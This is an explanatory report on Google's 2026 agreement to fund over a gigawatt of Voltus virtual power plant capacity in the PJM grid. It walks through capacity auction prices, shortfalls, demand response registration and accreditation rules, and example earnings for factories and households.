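# Google's One-Gigawatt Virtual Power Plant Deal with Voltus in the PJM Grid

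## The PJM grid, its shortage of capacity and virtual power plants

On October 22, 2026, Google and Voltus announced that Google will fund more than one gigawatt of virtual power plant capacity in PJM, the largest grid in the United States. Voltus is a California company that pays electricity customers to use less when the grid is short of power. The deal expands a 100-megawatt agreement from June at least tenfold. Howland (2026) reported it in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*, an article for the trade publication Utility Dive.

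One gigawatt is typically enough for about 800,000 homes in PJM, based on Insurance Journal's (2025) figure of 800 homes per megawatt. Google's purchase is about the capacity of a large nuclear reactor, but it will consist of other people's batteries and reductions in their electricity use. Whether that is a fair substitute for a power plant depends on what PJM is short of.

### What PJM does

PJM Interconnection, founded in 1927, runs the high-voltage grid for about 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C. It directs the operation of 88,417 miles of transmission lines, runs the wholesale electricity markets and plans new lines (PJM, 2026). Generating companies sell into its markets, and load-serving entities (the utilities and retailers that supply customers) buy there. PJM does not own power plants or bill households. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)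 approves the market rules, and an independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reviews competition and costs.

Under this arrangement, PJM relies on high prices more than planners' orders to get new plants built. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, for instance, has a legal duty to see that customers get reliable service, but the state relies on PJM's competitive markets for generation.

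### Energy and capacity

PJM runs markets for energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity that customers use, measured in megawatt-hours. Capacity is a commitment, measured in megawatts, to supply power or cut demand when the grid is short, and sellers earn money for it whether or not a shortage occurs.

Suppose a town draws 60 megawatts on average and 100 megawatts on the hottest afternoon in July. It uses 525,600 megawatt-hours a year, but somebody must keep 100 megawatts of supply, plus a reserve, ready for that one afternoon. Suppose residents and firms then cut demand by 5 megawatts in each of the ten hottest hours, and demand never exceeds 95 megawatts in any other hour. They save 50 megawatt-hours, about one ten-thousandth of the year's energy, but reduce the capacity the town needs by 5 percent.

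The capacity also costs far more than the energy. At the latest auction price of $325 per megawatt per day, 5 megawatts of capacity costs about $593,000 a year. The 50 megawatt-hours would cost about $24,000 even at $479 each, the price at PJM's western trading hub for July 2, 2026, which Micek (2026) reported as a summer record. Actual earnings follow the same pattern. Demand response, in which customers are paid to cut their use on request, brought in $523.6 million in PJM in 2025. Howland attributed 88 percent of that to emergency demand response, which PJM holds ready for shortages.

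PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) contrasts data centers' nearly constant demand with the seasonal and daily swings of older demand. Under the Google deal, other customers' cutbacks can offset a data center's demand when the grid is most strained, but power plants must still supply its energy the rest of the time.

### How the capacity auction sets a price

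PJM buys most of its capacity in auctions that each cover one delivery year, from June to May. It forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. For 2028/29, that meant 20 percent more installed capacity than the forecast peak.

Owners of power plants, batteries and demand response then offer megawatts at a price. PJM counts each resource at its accredited capacity, which reflects how much it is likely to help when the grid is short, rather than at its full rating. The model plant that PJM uses to calculate its price limit, for example, gets credit for about 79 percent of its rated output. PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until they meet a demand curve, which sets a higher price when capacity is scarcer, and pays every accepted seller the price at that point. Prices can be higher in areas with too few transmission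 lines to import enough power, though the last two auctions had a single price everywhere.

Load-serving entities pay for their customers' share of the capacity requirement and recover the cost in retail bills. Some don't pay the auction price because they supply their own capacity outside the auction or have fixed their costs through private contracts. For a 10-megawatt industrial customer exposed to the auction price, Peter Cavan of the energy company Unison Energy expects the monthly capacity charge to rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, according to Utility Dive.

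### Prices, shortfalls and the cap

The following figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), which covers the latest auction, held in July 2026. The total is the capacity PJM bought multiplied by the price, and the shortfall is in accredited megawatts for the whole region.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total, $ billion | Reserve margin (target) | Shortfall |
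|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% (17.7%) | none |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% (17.8%) | none |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% (18.6%) | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6,516 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6,831 MW |

In the auction for 2024/25, about 8,500 megawatts of offers found no buyer. In the auction for the following year, only about 1,000 megawatts went unsold, and the price was nine times as high. Data centers explain much of this change. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that the market monitor ties nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers. But PJM also changed its accreditation method for 2025/26 and attributes part of the later drop in supply to that change, which means that some of the lost capacity still physically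 existed but PJM no longer counted on it.

Prices have since levelled off because of a cap. After the office of Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained, PJM agreed to hold the price between roughly $175 and $325. FERC approved the agreement in April 2025 for two auctions (S&P Global, 2025), and the limits now cover four. The third, in July 2026, cleared at the cap, like the two before it.

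PJM also simulated that auction without the limits. The price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the zone of the Illinois utility ComEd, and the total cost was $29.7 billion. The extra $13.3 billion would have bought just 77 more megawatts, so the cap seems to have saved customers a great deal of money without making the immediate shortage much worse. However, the simulation reuses the offers that sellers made under the cap, and PJM does not know what they would have offered without one. Rerunning a single auction also cannot show which plants investors decided not to build, and PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment.

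A shortfall of 6,831 megawatts means slimmer reserves and a greater risk of blackouts than the one-day-in-ten-years standard allows, not that PJM expects blackouts in 2028. To fill the gap, PJM planned a "backstop" purchase of new supply for the fall of 2026. FERC approved only part of the plan, and PJM postponed the purchase just before it was due to open, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026). Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large loads, which are very large electricity users, mostly data centers. By early November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). A revision of that size suggests that much of the measured shortage came from the expected demand of data centers that may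 arrive late or not at all.

PJM plans to hold its next auction, for 2029/30, in December 2026, but state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor want it to wait until it has taken data centers out of the forecast. They argue that holding the auction on time threatens reliability and could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars, Howland (2026) reported on November 19 in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

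### How much demand is coming

PJM's demand peaked on July 2, 2026, during a heat wave. Metered demand reached 162,713 megawatts at 5:55 p.m., according to *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026). PJM's preliminary figure for the peak is higher, at 168,158 megawatts, because it adds back an estimate of the demand that customers cut at PJM's request. Metered demand alone stayed below the record of 165,563 megawatts set in August 2006, but the preliminary figure would break it.

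Canary Media's *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid* reported in October 2026 that PJM forecast 30 to 34 gigawatts of new demand from data centers and other large loads by the early 2030s. That is close to a fifth of today's peak and about thirty times Google's purchase. PJM's January 2026 forecast, which covers all kinds of demand, has the summer peak growing by 3.6 percent a year to about 222 gigawatts in 2036, according to PA Environment Daily (2026).

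The same forecast lowered the near-term figures, cutting the one for summer 2028 by 4.4 gigawatts. Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* attributes this partly to tighter vetting of data center requests. PJM has no queue of its own for new loads and relies on what utilities submit, so a project may be counted more than once if its developer approaches several utilities. For the next forecast, due in January 2027, utilities had to ask their large customers about duplicate requests, and PJM wants the near-term figures to be backed by firm commitments, such as a service or construction contract. It has also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to assess data center growth independently, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). The near-term figures could well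 drop again, given the utilities' cuts this fall.

### Why new power plants are slow to connect

A developer who wants to connect a power plant must first go through PJM's interconnection queue. PJM studies whether the lines can carry the plant's output and which upgrades the grid would need. The queue has had a backlog for years, and PJM is still clearing it.

The queue explains only part of the shortage. In July 2025, more than 46,000 megawatts of projects approved by PJM remained unbuilt, which PJM (2025) attributed to permits, supply chains and changing project economics. If built, those projects would probably have more than covered the later shortfalls, even after the discount for accreditation. Very little of this supply is reaching the auction. New plants and upgrades contributed 525 megawatts in July 2026, while coal capacity fell by 2,941 megawatts, mainly through closures and conversions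 to gas.

PJM normally holds the auction more than three years before the delivery year, but delays have shortened that to about 23 months. A high price announced that late can keep an old plant open, but it comes too late for most large plants that have not been started.

PJM is working with Tapestry, a Google project, to shorten the studies with AI, and it has opened a temporary fast track for up to ten large projects with state sponsorship. In November 2026 it proposed to study new large loads and new generation together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). None of these measures will produce much power before the delivery years that are already short of capacity, and this is the main reason resources that need no place in the queue are attractive.

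### Demand response and virtual power plants

Demand response, the oldest of those resources, takes two forms in PJM. Customers can take on a capacity commitment, which requires them to cut their electricity use when PJM calls, or they can offer cuts in the energy market when the price suits them. One customer can do both. An aggregator such as Voltus usually enrolls customers' sites, bundles their reductions and sells the bundle in PJM's markets.

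A distributed energy resource is a small resource at a customer's site, such as a battery, a smart thermostat or an industrial process that can slow down. A virtual power plant uses software to coordinate many of these so that the grid operator can call on them as one resource. S&P Global (2025) also includes rooftop solar, heat pumps and electric vehicles. The distinction between a virtual power plant and demand response is blurry, because a battery that powers a house during a shortage has the same effect on the grid as turning things off in the house.

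PJM's timetable for July 2 illustrates how an event would affect a hypothetical house in Baltimore with a battery and a smart thermostat, enrolled to respond on 30 minutes' notice. PJM alerts the aggregator at 3:45 p.m. At 4:15, the software raises the thermostat by a few degrees, which saves perhaps one kilowatt, and the battery starts to supply two kilowatts of the house's remaining demand. PJM releases its customers at 9:30 p.m. By then the battery has supplied 10.5 kilowatt-hours, and the air conditioner has to cool the house back to its usual temperature.

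A hypothetical factory in Ohio normally draws 5 megawatts and gets two hours' notice to cut its load. After an alert at 11:30 a.m., the manager finishes the current batch and stops a grinding line, bringing the load down to 3 megawatts by 1:30 p.m. and keeping it there for eight hours. The factory loses most of a shift's output on that line, but its 2-megawatt cut relieves the grid as much as about 670 of the Baltimore houses. One gigawatt would take about 330,000 such houses or 500 such factories.

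ESG News' *Google, Voltus Launch 100MW Virtual Power Plant Deal* suggests that customers may not notice these adjustments. That is plausible for a battery, or for a thermostat on a mild day, but less plausible for five hours of reduced cooling on July 2, when Baltimore reached 102 degrees Fahrenheit, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization. Such calls are not rare. PJM used demand response six times in the summer of 2025, according to its 2026 summer outlook (PJM, 2026).

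Demand response made up about 5 percent of the capacity PJM secured for 2028/29. The auction itself cleared 7,017 megawatts of demand response, which was all that was offered and about 300 megawatts less than in the previous auction. If PJM credited Google's gigawatt in full, it would equal one-seventh of that amount and about 15 percent of the shortfall. The July auction was also the first to admit distributed energy resources as a separate category, under FERC Order 2222, but nobody offered any.

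## What Google and Voltus agreed in June and October 2026

When an aggregator sells capacity in PJM's auction, load-serving entities share the cost. Under its contract with Voltus, Google itself pays for the capacity, and Voltus delivers it directly to a load-serving entity. Voltus had been offering this arrangement to data center companies for eight months before Google signed.

### Voltus

Voltus started in 2016 and is based in San Francisco, according to ESG Today's *Google Signs “Bring Your Own Capacity” Agreement with Voltus*. It manages more than 9 gigawatts of demand response and virtual power plants across the United States, Canary Media reported in October 2026, and wants to reach 20 gigawatts by 2030. On October 8, two weeks before the larger Google deal, Voltus announced it had raised $225 million. Generation Investment Management led the round, alongside Activate Capital and the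 energy trader Vitol. The Google contracts would provide about a tenth of the growth Voltus plans by 2030.

Until recently, Voltus worked mainly with commercial and industrial customers. In February 2026 it partnered with the energy retailer Octopus Energy U.S. to add household devices in PJM and other markets, Latitude Media reported. In August, Sunrun, which supplies homes with solar panels and batteries, agreed to provide capacity from some of its systems. That agreement covers PJM and the neighboring MISO grid, according to *US data centre power goes distributed* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026).

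These partners already have household customers, so Voltus does not have to recruit every household itself. Voltus also offers incentives to electricity resellers, which can pass them on to their customers, according to *Google will pay you to use less power* (Cooter, 2026). A family in Google's virtual power plant may therefore deal only with its battery supplier or electricity retailer, and those companies will presumably want a share of the money.

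Voltus has also been preparing to install more batteries at businesses. On June 10, eight days after the first Google deal, Voltus (2026) announced that it had bought Brightfield AI, whose software reduces the time and cost of developing battery projects, for an undisclosed price. By Voltus's figures, commercial and industrial customers use 60 percent of US electricity but host less than 1 percent of installed battery capacity. Voltus and Brightfield planned to start by searching Voltus's existing customer sites for places to put batteries that could serve data center contracts, according to Latitude Media's *Voltus is acquiring energy storage startup Brightfield AI*. A factory with a battery can draw less power from the grid without stopping a production line, so Voltus could get more capacity from sites whose managers are unwilling to interrupt work.

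### The launch of Bring Your Own Capacity

In September 2025, Voltus launched Bring Your Own Capacity, a product in which a data center company pays for a virtual power plant made up of other electricity customers (Voltus, 2025). Its launch partner was Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a developer of gigawatt-scale data centers.

The product did not need new market rules. According to Latitude Media's *Inside the first bring your own VPP program for data centers*, Voltus was betting that virtual power plants for data centers depended more on the right commercial structure than on redesigning power markets. Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers, had long used contracts to move accredited capacity into a utility's portfolio. Latitude Media's *Voltus launches bring your own capacity partnership with Octopus* describes the product as an evolution of those contracts, with homes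 and businesses supplying the capacity.

Voltus also promised speed. Power Magazine explained that a developer can have Voltus assemble the capacity while the data center is under construction. But at the launch, Canary Media identified utilities' cooperation as the main condition for the plan's success. A utility that does not accept the capacity as a substitute for other supply has little reason to connect the data center sooner.

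Cloverleaf helped launch the product, but Google was the first customer Voltus named. As of late October 2026, Google was also the only data center developer with a publicly announced deal. Other suppliers are pursuing the same buyers. Touriño Jacobo reported that by August, Sunrun, Tesla and the energy platform Renew Home had announced a plan to offer more than 16 gigawatts of flexible capacity to hyperscalers and utilities.

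### The June agreement

On June 2, 2026, Google and Voltus announced a three-year agreement for up to 100 megawatts of accredited capacity in PJM. The companies said no hyperscaler had directly funded a virtual power plant before. Participating customers can be residential, commercial or industrial, a Voltus spokesperson told Utility Dive (*Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM*, 2026).

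Voltus (2026) announced up to 100 megawatts "each year", which could mean the same 100 megawatts for three years or another 100 megawatts every year. The first reading is more likely, because Voltus's chief executive, Dana Guernsey, later called the agreement "the first 100 megawatts". The figure is a maximum, and the companies did not announce a minimum.

Voltus described the agreement as an initial phase. In *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026), Guernsey told Heatmap News that the companies had always wanted something larger, and that a working deal made a tenfold increase easier to explain. But they announced the increase before the first 100 megawatts had started operating, so Google expanded the deal based on Voltus's recruitment and its record elsewhere.

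### The October expansion

The October 22 agreement adds 1,070 megawatts to the original 100, for a total of 1,170. These figures come from the companies' announcement, as reported in *Google funds a 1GW virtual power plant with Voltus in PJM* (Stan, 2026).

Other outlets used rounder numbers. Howland reported more than 1 gigawatt, and Heatmap News reported another gigawatt on top of the June deal. Pattanaik (2026), in *Google and Voltus expand virtual power plant to 1GW in PJM*, gave 1 gigawatt as the total, which is probably rounding. Google described a tenfold expansion of its initial commitment, which fits the more exact figures reasonably well.

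The June announcement specified accredited capacity, but Stan's account of the October deal leaves unclear whether the additional 1,070 megawatts are accredited too. If they measured what customers could cut, and PJM credited them at 80 percent, for example, they would count as 856 megawatts. The whole virtual power plant would then provide 956 megawatts of accredited capacity, slightly less than the advertised gigawatt.

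At 1 gigawatt, Google's virtual power plant would be more than 50 times the North American average. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted about 37.5 gigawatts of virtual power plant capacity in North America in 2025, spread over roughly 2,000 plants, according to Heatmap News, or about 19 megawatts per plant. Google's deal is separate from the 1 gigawatt of demand response that the company says it has made available at its own data centers through agreements with utilities.

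Google is also buying nuclear power. On October 6, it signed a 20-year agreement with the power company Constellation for 890 megawatts, Stan reported. The Voltus deal is larger in megawatts, but a nuclear plant also produces energy through most of the year.

### How the contract works

The reports by Latitude Media, Stan and Heatmap News describe an arrangement with roughly these steps:

1. Google commits to funding a virtual power plant in the region where it needs power, and pays Voltus for the capacity.
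2. Voltus enrolls homes and businesses that can reduce their use of grid power.
3. PJM determines how much accredited capacity their reductions are worth.
4. Voltus delivers that capacity to a load-serving entity, which uses it to offset the data center's demand.
5. When the grid is under strain, Voltus signals the customers to cut their use. It pays them directly or through savings on their electricity bills.

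Suppose a utility needs 1,000 megawatts of accredited capacity, of which 100 are for a Google data center. If Voltus delivers 100 megawatts from homes and businesses, the utility has to find only 900 elsewhere. At the latest auction price, those 100 megawatts are worth about $12 million a year. The data center uses as much electricity as before, including during a shortage, while the enrolled customers use less.

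In this example, the utility benefits first, and the companies have not explained how Google would recover its money. The utility could lower the data center's capacity charges or agree to connect it sooner. Guernsey told Canary Media that the long contract lets Google show utilities and state regulators that the capacity will last, which suggests Google cares at least as much about getting its data centers approved as about its electricity bill.

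No PJM-wide rule requires Google's purchase, because FERC rejected PJM's plan to make new data centers supply their own capacity or face cuts in an emergency. Latitude Media reported in June that Voltus was also considering selling capacity in PJM's backstop purchase. If that backstop purchase shrinks as much as the Jefferies analysts thought possible, private contracts like Google's will matter more to Voltus.

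### Accreditation risk

Voltus can estimate how much its customers will cut their electricity use, but PJM decides how many megawatts to credit. Latitude Media defines accreditation risk as the financial liability if a grid operator does not credit a resource at its expected value.

Suppose Voltus has promised 100 megawatts of accredited capacity and expects PJM to credit its customers at 80 percent. It therefore enrolls customers who can cut 125 megawatts. If PJM then lowers the rating to 70 percent, the same customers count for only 87.5 megawatts. Somebody has to enroll customers who can cut another 18 megawatts or buy 12.5 megawatts of accredited capacity elsewhere, which would cost about $1.5 million a year at the latest auction price.

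PJM made changes of this kind for 2025/26. A contract that runs through 2040 covers more than a dozen delivery years, and PJM could revise its ratings in any of them.

Voltus's willingness to carry this risk seems to have helped it win the contract. According to Latitude Media, Caroline Golin, Google's former head of global energy, said on the podcast *Open Circuit* that when Google wanted large-scale flexible capacity in PJM, Voltus was the only provider that would absorb the accreditation risk. She said it was also the only one to offer a contract like "every other PPA we've ever signed".

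A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a power project's output. Guernsey makes the same comparison in *What Google’s virtual power plant in PJM says about the race* (Trabish, 2026). According to Golin, the other providers wanted Google to help them find customers and to fund work on aggregation and policy. Voltus instead offered Google a set quantity of capacity to buy.

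Golin's account is useful because she knows how Google buys energy, but she was describing the negotiations before the June deal. Neither company has said publicly whether Voltus carries the same risk on all 1,170 megawatts. If it does, the change of rating in the example would leave Voltus 146 megawatts short and cost it about $17 million a year, a considerable expense for a company that has just raised $225 million. Voltus could limit that expense by enrolling more customers than it expects to need.

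Accreditation risk also excludes the possibility that PJM credits the customers in full but they ignore the signal on a hot afternoon. Golin's remarks do not address who would pay if that happened.

### The term through 2040

Voltus is asking its customers to commit to cutting their electricity use or supplying battery power through 2040, according to Canary Media. Heatmap News reports that Google's agreement with Voltus also extends through 2040, so the first 100 megawatts will probably continue beyond their original three years.

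The contract is much longer than most demand response programs require. PJM's auction covers one delivery year at a time, so a business that buys a battery to earn capacity payments cannot know what it will earn a few years later. A business that joined Google's virtual power plant in 2028 could count on about 12 years of contracted revenue, and it could show the contract to a lender. How much this helps depends on the size of the payments and whether they are fixed or follow the auction price.

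A long commitment could also deter some customers. A manufacturer may not know whether it will still run the same production line in 2035, and many households will move before 2040. Batteries seem better suited to the contract than changes to industrial processes, because a battery can stay in place even if the business changes its operations.

### Equipment and the ban on backup generators

Customers can take part with batteries, smart thermostats and other flexible equipment, but not with fossil-fueled backup generators. Guernsey told Canary Media that Google had committed to entirely carbon-free capacity from the virtual power plant.

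This excludes a familiar form of demand response, in which a factory or hospital starts a diesel generator and draws less power from the grid while its equipment keeps running. On its website, Voltus offers to pay businesses for switching to batteries or "qualified generators". Some of its existing customers may therefore be unable to join Google's virtual power plant unless they install a battery or find equipment they can turn off.

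Voltus will also have to check how each site achieves its reduction, because a meter that records only a factory's grid use shows the same drop whether the manager stopped a machine or started a generator. The carbon-free label applies to the equipment at the site, not to all the electricity involved. For example, a battery that charges from PJM's grid stores power that comes partly from gas and coal plants.

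### The schedule

The first capacity should be available in 2027. Guernsey told Heatmap News that the first phase is oversubscribed, so Voltus appears to have found more willing customers than it needs for the initial 100 megawatts. Those customers have not yet cut their electricity use under this contract.

Google and Voltus plan to add the larger amount over three or four years, according to Heatmap News, which would bring it to full size between late 2029 and late 2030. Canary Media reported that Google had not shared a timeline, so the three or four years may be an estimate rather than a firm schedule.

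On this timetable, much of the capacity would arrive too late for the 2028/29 shortfall. In 2025, Guernsey had presented Bring Your Own Capacity as a way to fill the gap until the early 2030s. Google's version would reach full size near the end of that period and then continue for another decade.

Voltus would have to add roughly 270 to 360 megawatts a year. Guernsey says this will add to the capacity Voltus already bids into PJM's market. The yearly amount is small compared with Voltus's national plans, but the amount of demand response in PJM's auction has recently shrunk. A contract through 2040 should make recruitment easier.

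### What the companies have not disclosed

Google and Voltus have not published the contract, and several of its main terms remain unknown.

- They have not given a price. At the latest auction price, 1,170 megawatts of accredited capacity would cost about $139 million a year. Google may be paying more than that to get a long contract with less risk, or less if Voltus can enroll customers cheaply. Nor is it known how much of the money Voltus keeps.
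- They have not said how much of the capacity will come from homes and how much from businesses, with which Voltus has more experience.
- They have not identified the locations of the customers beyond the PJM region, which stretches from Illinois to Virginia. When the transmission lines into an area are full, cuts in demand elsewhere do little to help it.
- Google has not named the data centers that the capacity will support, or said whether they are existing or planned. Press reports do not name the load-serving entities that will receive it either. Without this information, outsiders cannot compare the capacity with the demand it is meant to offset.
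- The penalties are also unknown. These include what Voltus would owe Google for delivering too little, and what a customer would owe for failing to respond or for leaving before 2040. Strict penalties would make the capacity more dependable but discourage people from enrolling, especially households that can't predict where they will be living in the 2030s.

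## How demand response is measured and paid in PJM

PJM credits a virtual power plant like Google's with capacity based on each site's past electricity use, the level to which the customer promises to cut that use, and a rating that applies to all demand response. The same figures determine how much a factory or household could earn at the auction price. Google and Voltus have not disclosed their payments, so the auction price is the best available guide to them.

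### Capacity payments and energy payments

PJM calls the capacity form of demand response "load management" and the energy form "economic demand response." Customers in load management face penalties if they fail to cut their electricity use. In the economic program, PJM dispatches customers much like generators when the market price is above their offers (PJM, 2023).

Load management includes pre-emergency and emergency demand response. Sites normally register as pre-emergency, which lets PJM call them before it declares an emergency. The emergency category is for sites that rely on a generator whose environmental permit restricts when it can run. Google has ruled out fossil-fueled generators, so its customers would probably register as pre-emergency.

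The *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (McAnany, 2026) lists 20,883 locations with 8,821 megawatts in load management for 2025/26. The economic program had 1,543 locations with 3,016 megawatts, and more than a thousand took part in both.

Demand response earned $523.6 million in 2025, up 240 percent from $153.7 million in 2024, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Emergency and pre-emergency demand response accounted for $460.3 million, economic demand response for $24.1 million, and reserves and regulation (the service that keeps supply and demand in balance from moment to moment) for the remaining $39.2 million. The market monitor attributes the increase mainly to higher capacity prices, so it is not evidence that customers' cuts in electricity use grew at the same rate.

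### The legal basis

US law leaves retail electricity sales to the states, so it was unclear whether FERC could require a wholesale market to pay retail customers for using less. In 2011, FERC told grid operators in Order 745 to pay the full wholesale energy price for a cut in electricity use if the cut saves other buyers more than it costs them. PJM applies this condition through a threshold price it sets each month.

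Power producers sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the order in 2014. In January 2016, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–2 in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, holding that FERC may regulate practices that directly affect wholesale prices, even if they also influence retail customers. The case concerned energy payments, but a defeat for FERC would also have threatened demand response in the capacity auctions.

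The Court left the level of payment to FERC, and PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, still thinks it is too high. Suppose the wholesale price is $300 per megawatt-hour and the generation part of a factory's retail rate is $80. A factory that cuts its use by one megawatt-hour receives $300 and also avoids paying $80 for the power, so it gains $380 from a cut worth $300 to the grid. Monitoring Analytics would have PJM subtract the $80 and pay the factory $220.

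### Registering a site

Manual 18 sets out the capacity rules, and PJM (2026) prepared its latest revision to take effect in September 2026. To sell demand response in the auction, an aggregator must give PJM a plan at least 30 days beforehand. The plan can include customers the aggregator has not signed yet, if the aggregator provides financial security for them. An aggregator can therefore sell capacity before it recruits the customers who will supply much of it.

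Suppose an aggregator has sold one megawatt for the 2028/29 delivery year and signs up a factory in Pennsylvania to supply it. The aggregator must register the factory about two weeks before the delivery year starts on June 1. The registration includes the factory's utility account number, its past peak use, the level it will cut its use to, and how much notice it needs. PJM rejects any registration not approved by May 31.

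The standard notice is 30 minutes. PJM allows one or two hours if a faster cut would damage equipment or products or create a safety hazard, or if the switch to backup generation is manual and slow. Large groups of households can also get more time if the aggregator cannot reach them all within 30 minutes. The Pennsylvania factory has a furnace that must cool gradually, so it qualifies for two hours.

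An aggregator can combine sites into one resource if they share a utility and a transmission zone. A site cannot be in both load management and a distributed energy resource aggregation for the same period, which prevents an aggregator from selling the same kilowatt twice.

PJM deals directly with the aggregator, not the factory. The aggregator's contract with the factory determines how they share the payment and what the factory owes if it fails to respond.

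### The nominated reduction

Most of the calculation depends on two numbers. The peak load contribution is the demand for which a customer pays capacity charges, and the utility typically bases it on the customer's use during five of the grid's peak hours. The firm service level is the demand to which the customer promises to cut when PJM calls. The difference between them, adjusted for power lost on the way to the site, is the nominated reduction:

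Summer nomination = peak load contribution − (summer firm service level × loss factor)

If the factory has a peak load contribution of 3 megawatts and can cut its use to 2 megawatts by stopping its furnace, it can nominate 1 megawatt, ignoring losses. A factory that already cuts its use during the grid's peak hours to save on capacity charges has a lower peak load contribution, so it has less to sell.

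For November through April, PJM uses a different reference:

Winter nomination = [(winter peak load × weather adjustment) − winter firm service level] × loss factor

The weather adjustment scales the site's use to a normal winter peak in its zone. If the factory's winter peak load is 2.5 megawatts and the adjustment is 1.04, its reference is 2.6 megawatts. It must promise to cut its use to 1.6 megawatts in winter to nominate the same 1 megawatt as in summer.

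A site's winter peak load is an average over five peak days from an earlier winter. Through 2026/27, PJM uses the site's highest hourly load between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. on each of those days. From 2027/28, it uses only the load from 8 to 9 a.m., when winter demand is often high. This change can lower a site's winter peak load but not raise it, and a shop that opens at 10 a.m. may have almost no load left to nominate.

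For a year-round commitment, a group of sites counts for no more than the lower of its total summer reduction and its total winter (November through April) reduction. The aggregator can offer the excess summer reduction separately, but PJM accepts that offer only if it can be matched with extra winter capacity from another seller. In the latest auction, PJM matched all 329.9 megawatts of summer-only demand response. A thermostat that controls only an air conditioner depends on this matching because it can't reduce demand in winter.

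Customers can instead guarantee a fixed drop in their use. PJM compares their use during a call with both an estimate of what they would have used and their peak load contribution, and credits the smaller reduction. This method is stricter, and a customer whose use is often below its peak has little reason to choose it.

### Accreditation and availability

PJM converts the nominated reduction into accredited capacity with a single percentage for all demand response:

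Accredited capacity = nominated reduction × accreditation rating

PJM sets the rating by simulating shortages and estimating how much each type of resource would reduce them, compared with a resource that never fails. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* lists ratings of 91 percent for demand response, 96 percent for nuclear, 78 percent for efficient gas plants and 59 percent for four-hour batteries. The factory's 1 megawatt therefore counts as 0.91 megawatts of accredited capacity.

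The following figures come from PJM's report on the latest auction. Dividing the accredited offers by the offers before accreditation gives the rating.

| Delivery year | Offered before accreditation, MW | Rating | Cleared, accredited MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 9,321 | 109% | 7,993 |
| 2025/26 | 8,010 | 76% | 6,065 |
| 2026/27 | 8,020 | 69% | 5,531 |
| 2027/28 | 7,938 | 92% | 7,299 |
| 2028/29 | 7,714 | 91% | 7,017 |

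The rating was above 100 percent in 2024/25 because PJM assumed that each megawatt cut from peak demand also reduced the reserves needed. PJM introduced the present method the following year. Between 2025/26 and 2028/29, offers before accreditation fell by 4 percent, while the accredited amount that cleared rose by 16 percent. PJM (2025) likewise attributed the large increase for 2027/28 to the higher rating, with little change in the amount offered. The 92 percent rating for that year was higher than that of any other resource except nuclear, according to Energy Central's *PJM's ELCC Class Ratings Show the Vital Role of Demand Response*.

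The rating rose as PJM extended the hours in which customers must respond. Through May 2027, they must be available between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. from May to October, and between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. the rest of the year. From June 2027, they must be available at all hours, for an unlimited number of calls, except during approved maintenance between October and April. The change makes demand response more useful on winter nights, but a factory must also keep someone ready to stop the furnace at 3 a.m. For the 2027/28 rating, PJM also planned to update its estimate of how demand response performs in winter.

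Monitoring Analytics considers demand response's rating "significantly overstated" because PJM assumes that customers deliver everything they have sold. Power plants' ratings reflect their actual outages, and treating demand response differently is hard to justify now that PJM calls on it regularly.

The rating will probably fall in later years. PJM expects more of its risk to come from long winter shortages, when batteries run down and need power to recharge. In PJM's model, power plants can help recharge them but demand response cannot, which lowers the value of demand response. PJM's projections beyond 2029/30 are not binding, but a falling rating would add to the accreditation risk on a contract through 2040.

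### What a factory and a household would earn

The auction price for the 2027/28 delivery year was $333.44 per megawatt-day. One accredited megawatt earns $122,039 over that year, which has 366 days because it includes February 29, 2028. The latest price, $325.00 for 2028/29, comes to $118,625 over 365 days.

The table applies these prices to 1 megawatt at a factory and 1 kilowatt at a house, both available all year. It assumes that the aggregator keeps 30 percent and ignores losses.

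| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| One accredited megawatt | $122,039 | $118,625 |
| Accreditation rating | 92% | 91% |
| Factory, before the aggregator's share | $112,276 | $107,949 |
| Factory, after the aggregator's share | $78,593 | $75,564 |
| Household, before the aggregator's share | $112.28 | $107.95 |
| Household, after the aggregator's share | $78.59 | $75.56 |

For 2026/27, when the rating is 69 percent, the factory's megawatt earns about $82,900 before the aggregator takes its share. The price for 2027/28 is barely higher, so nearly all of the increase to $112,276 comes from the higher rating.

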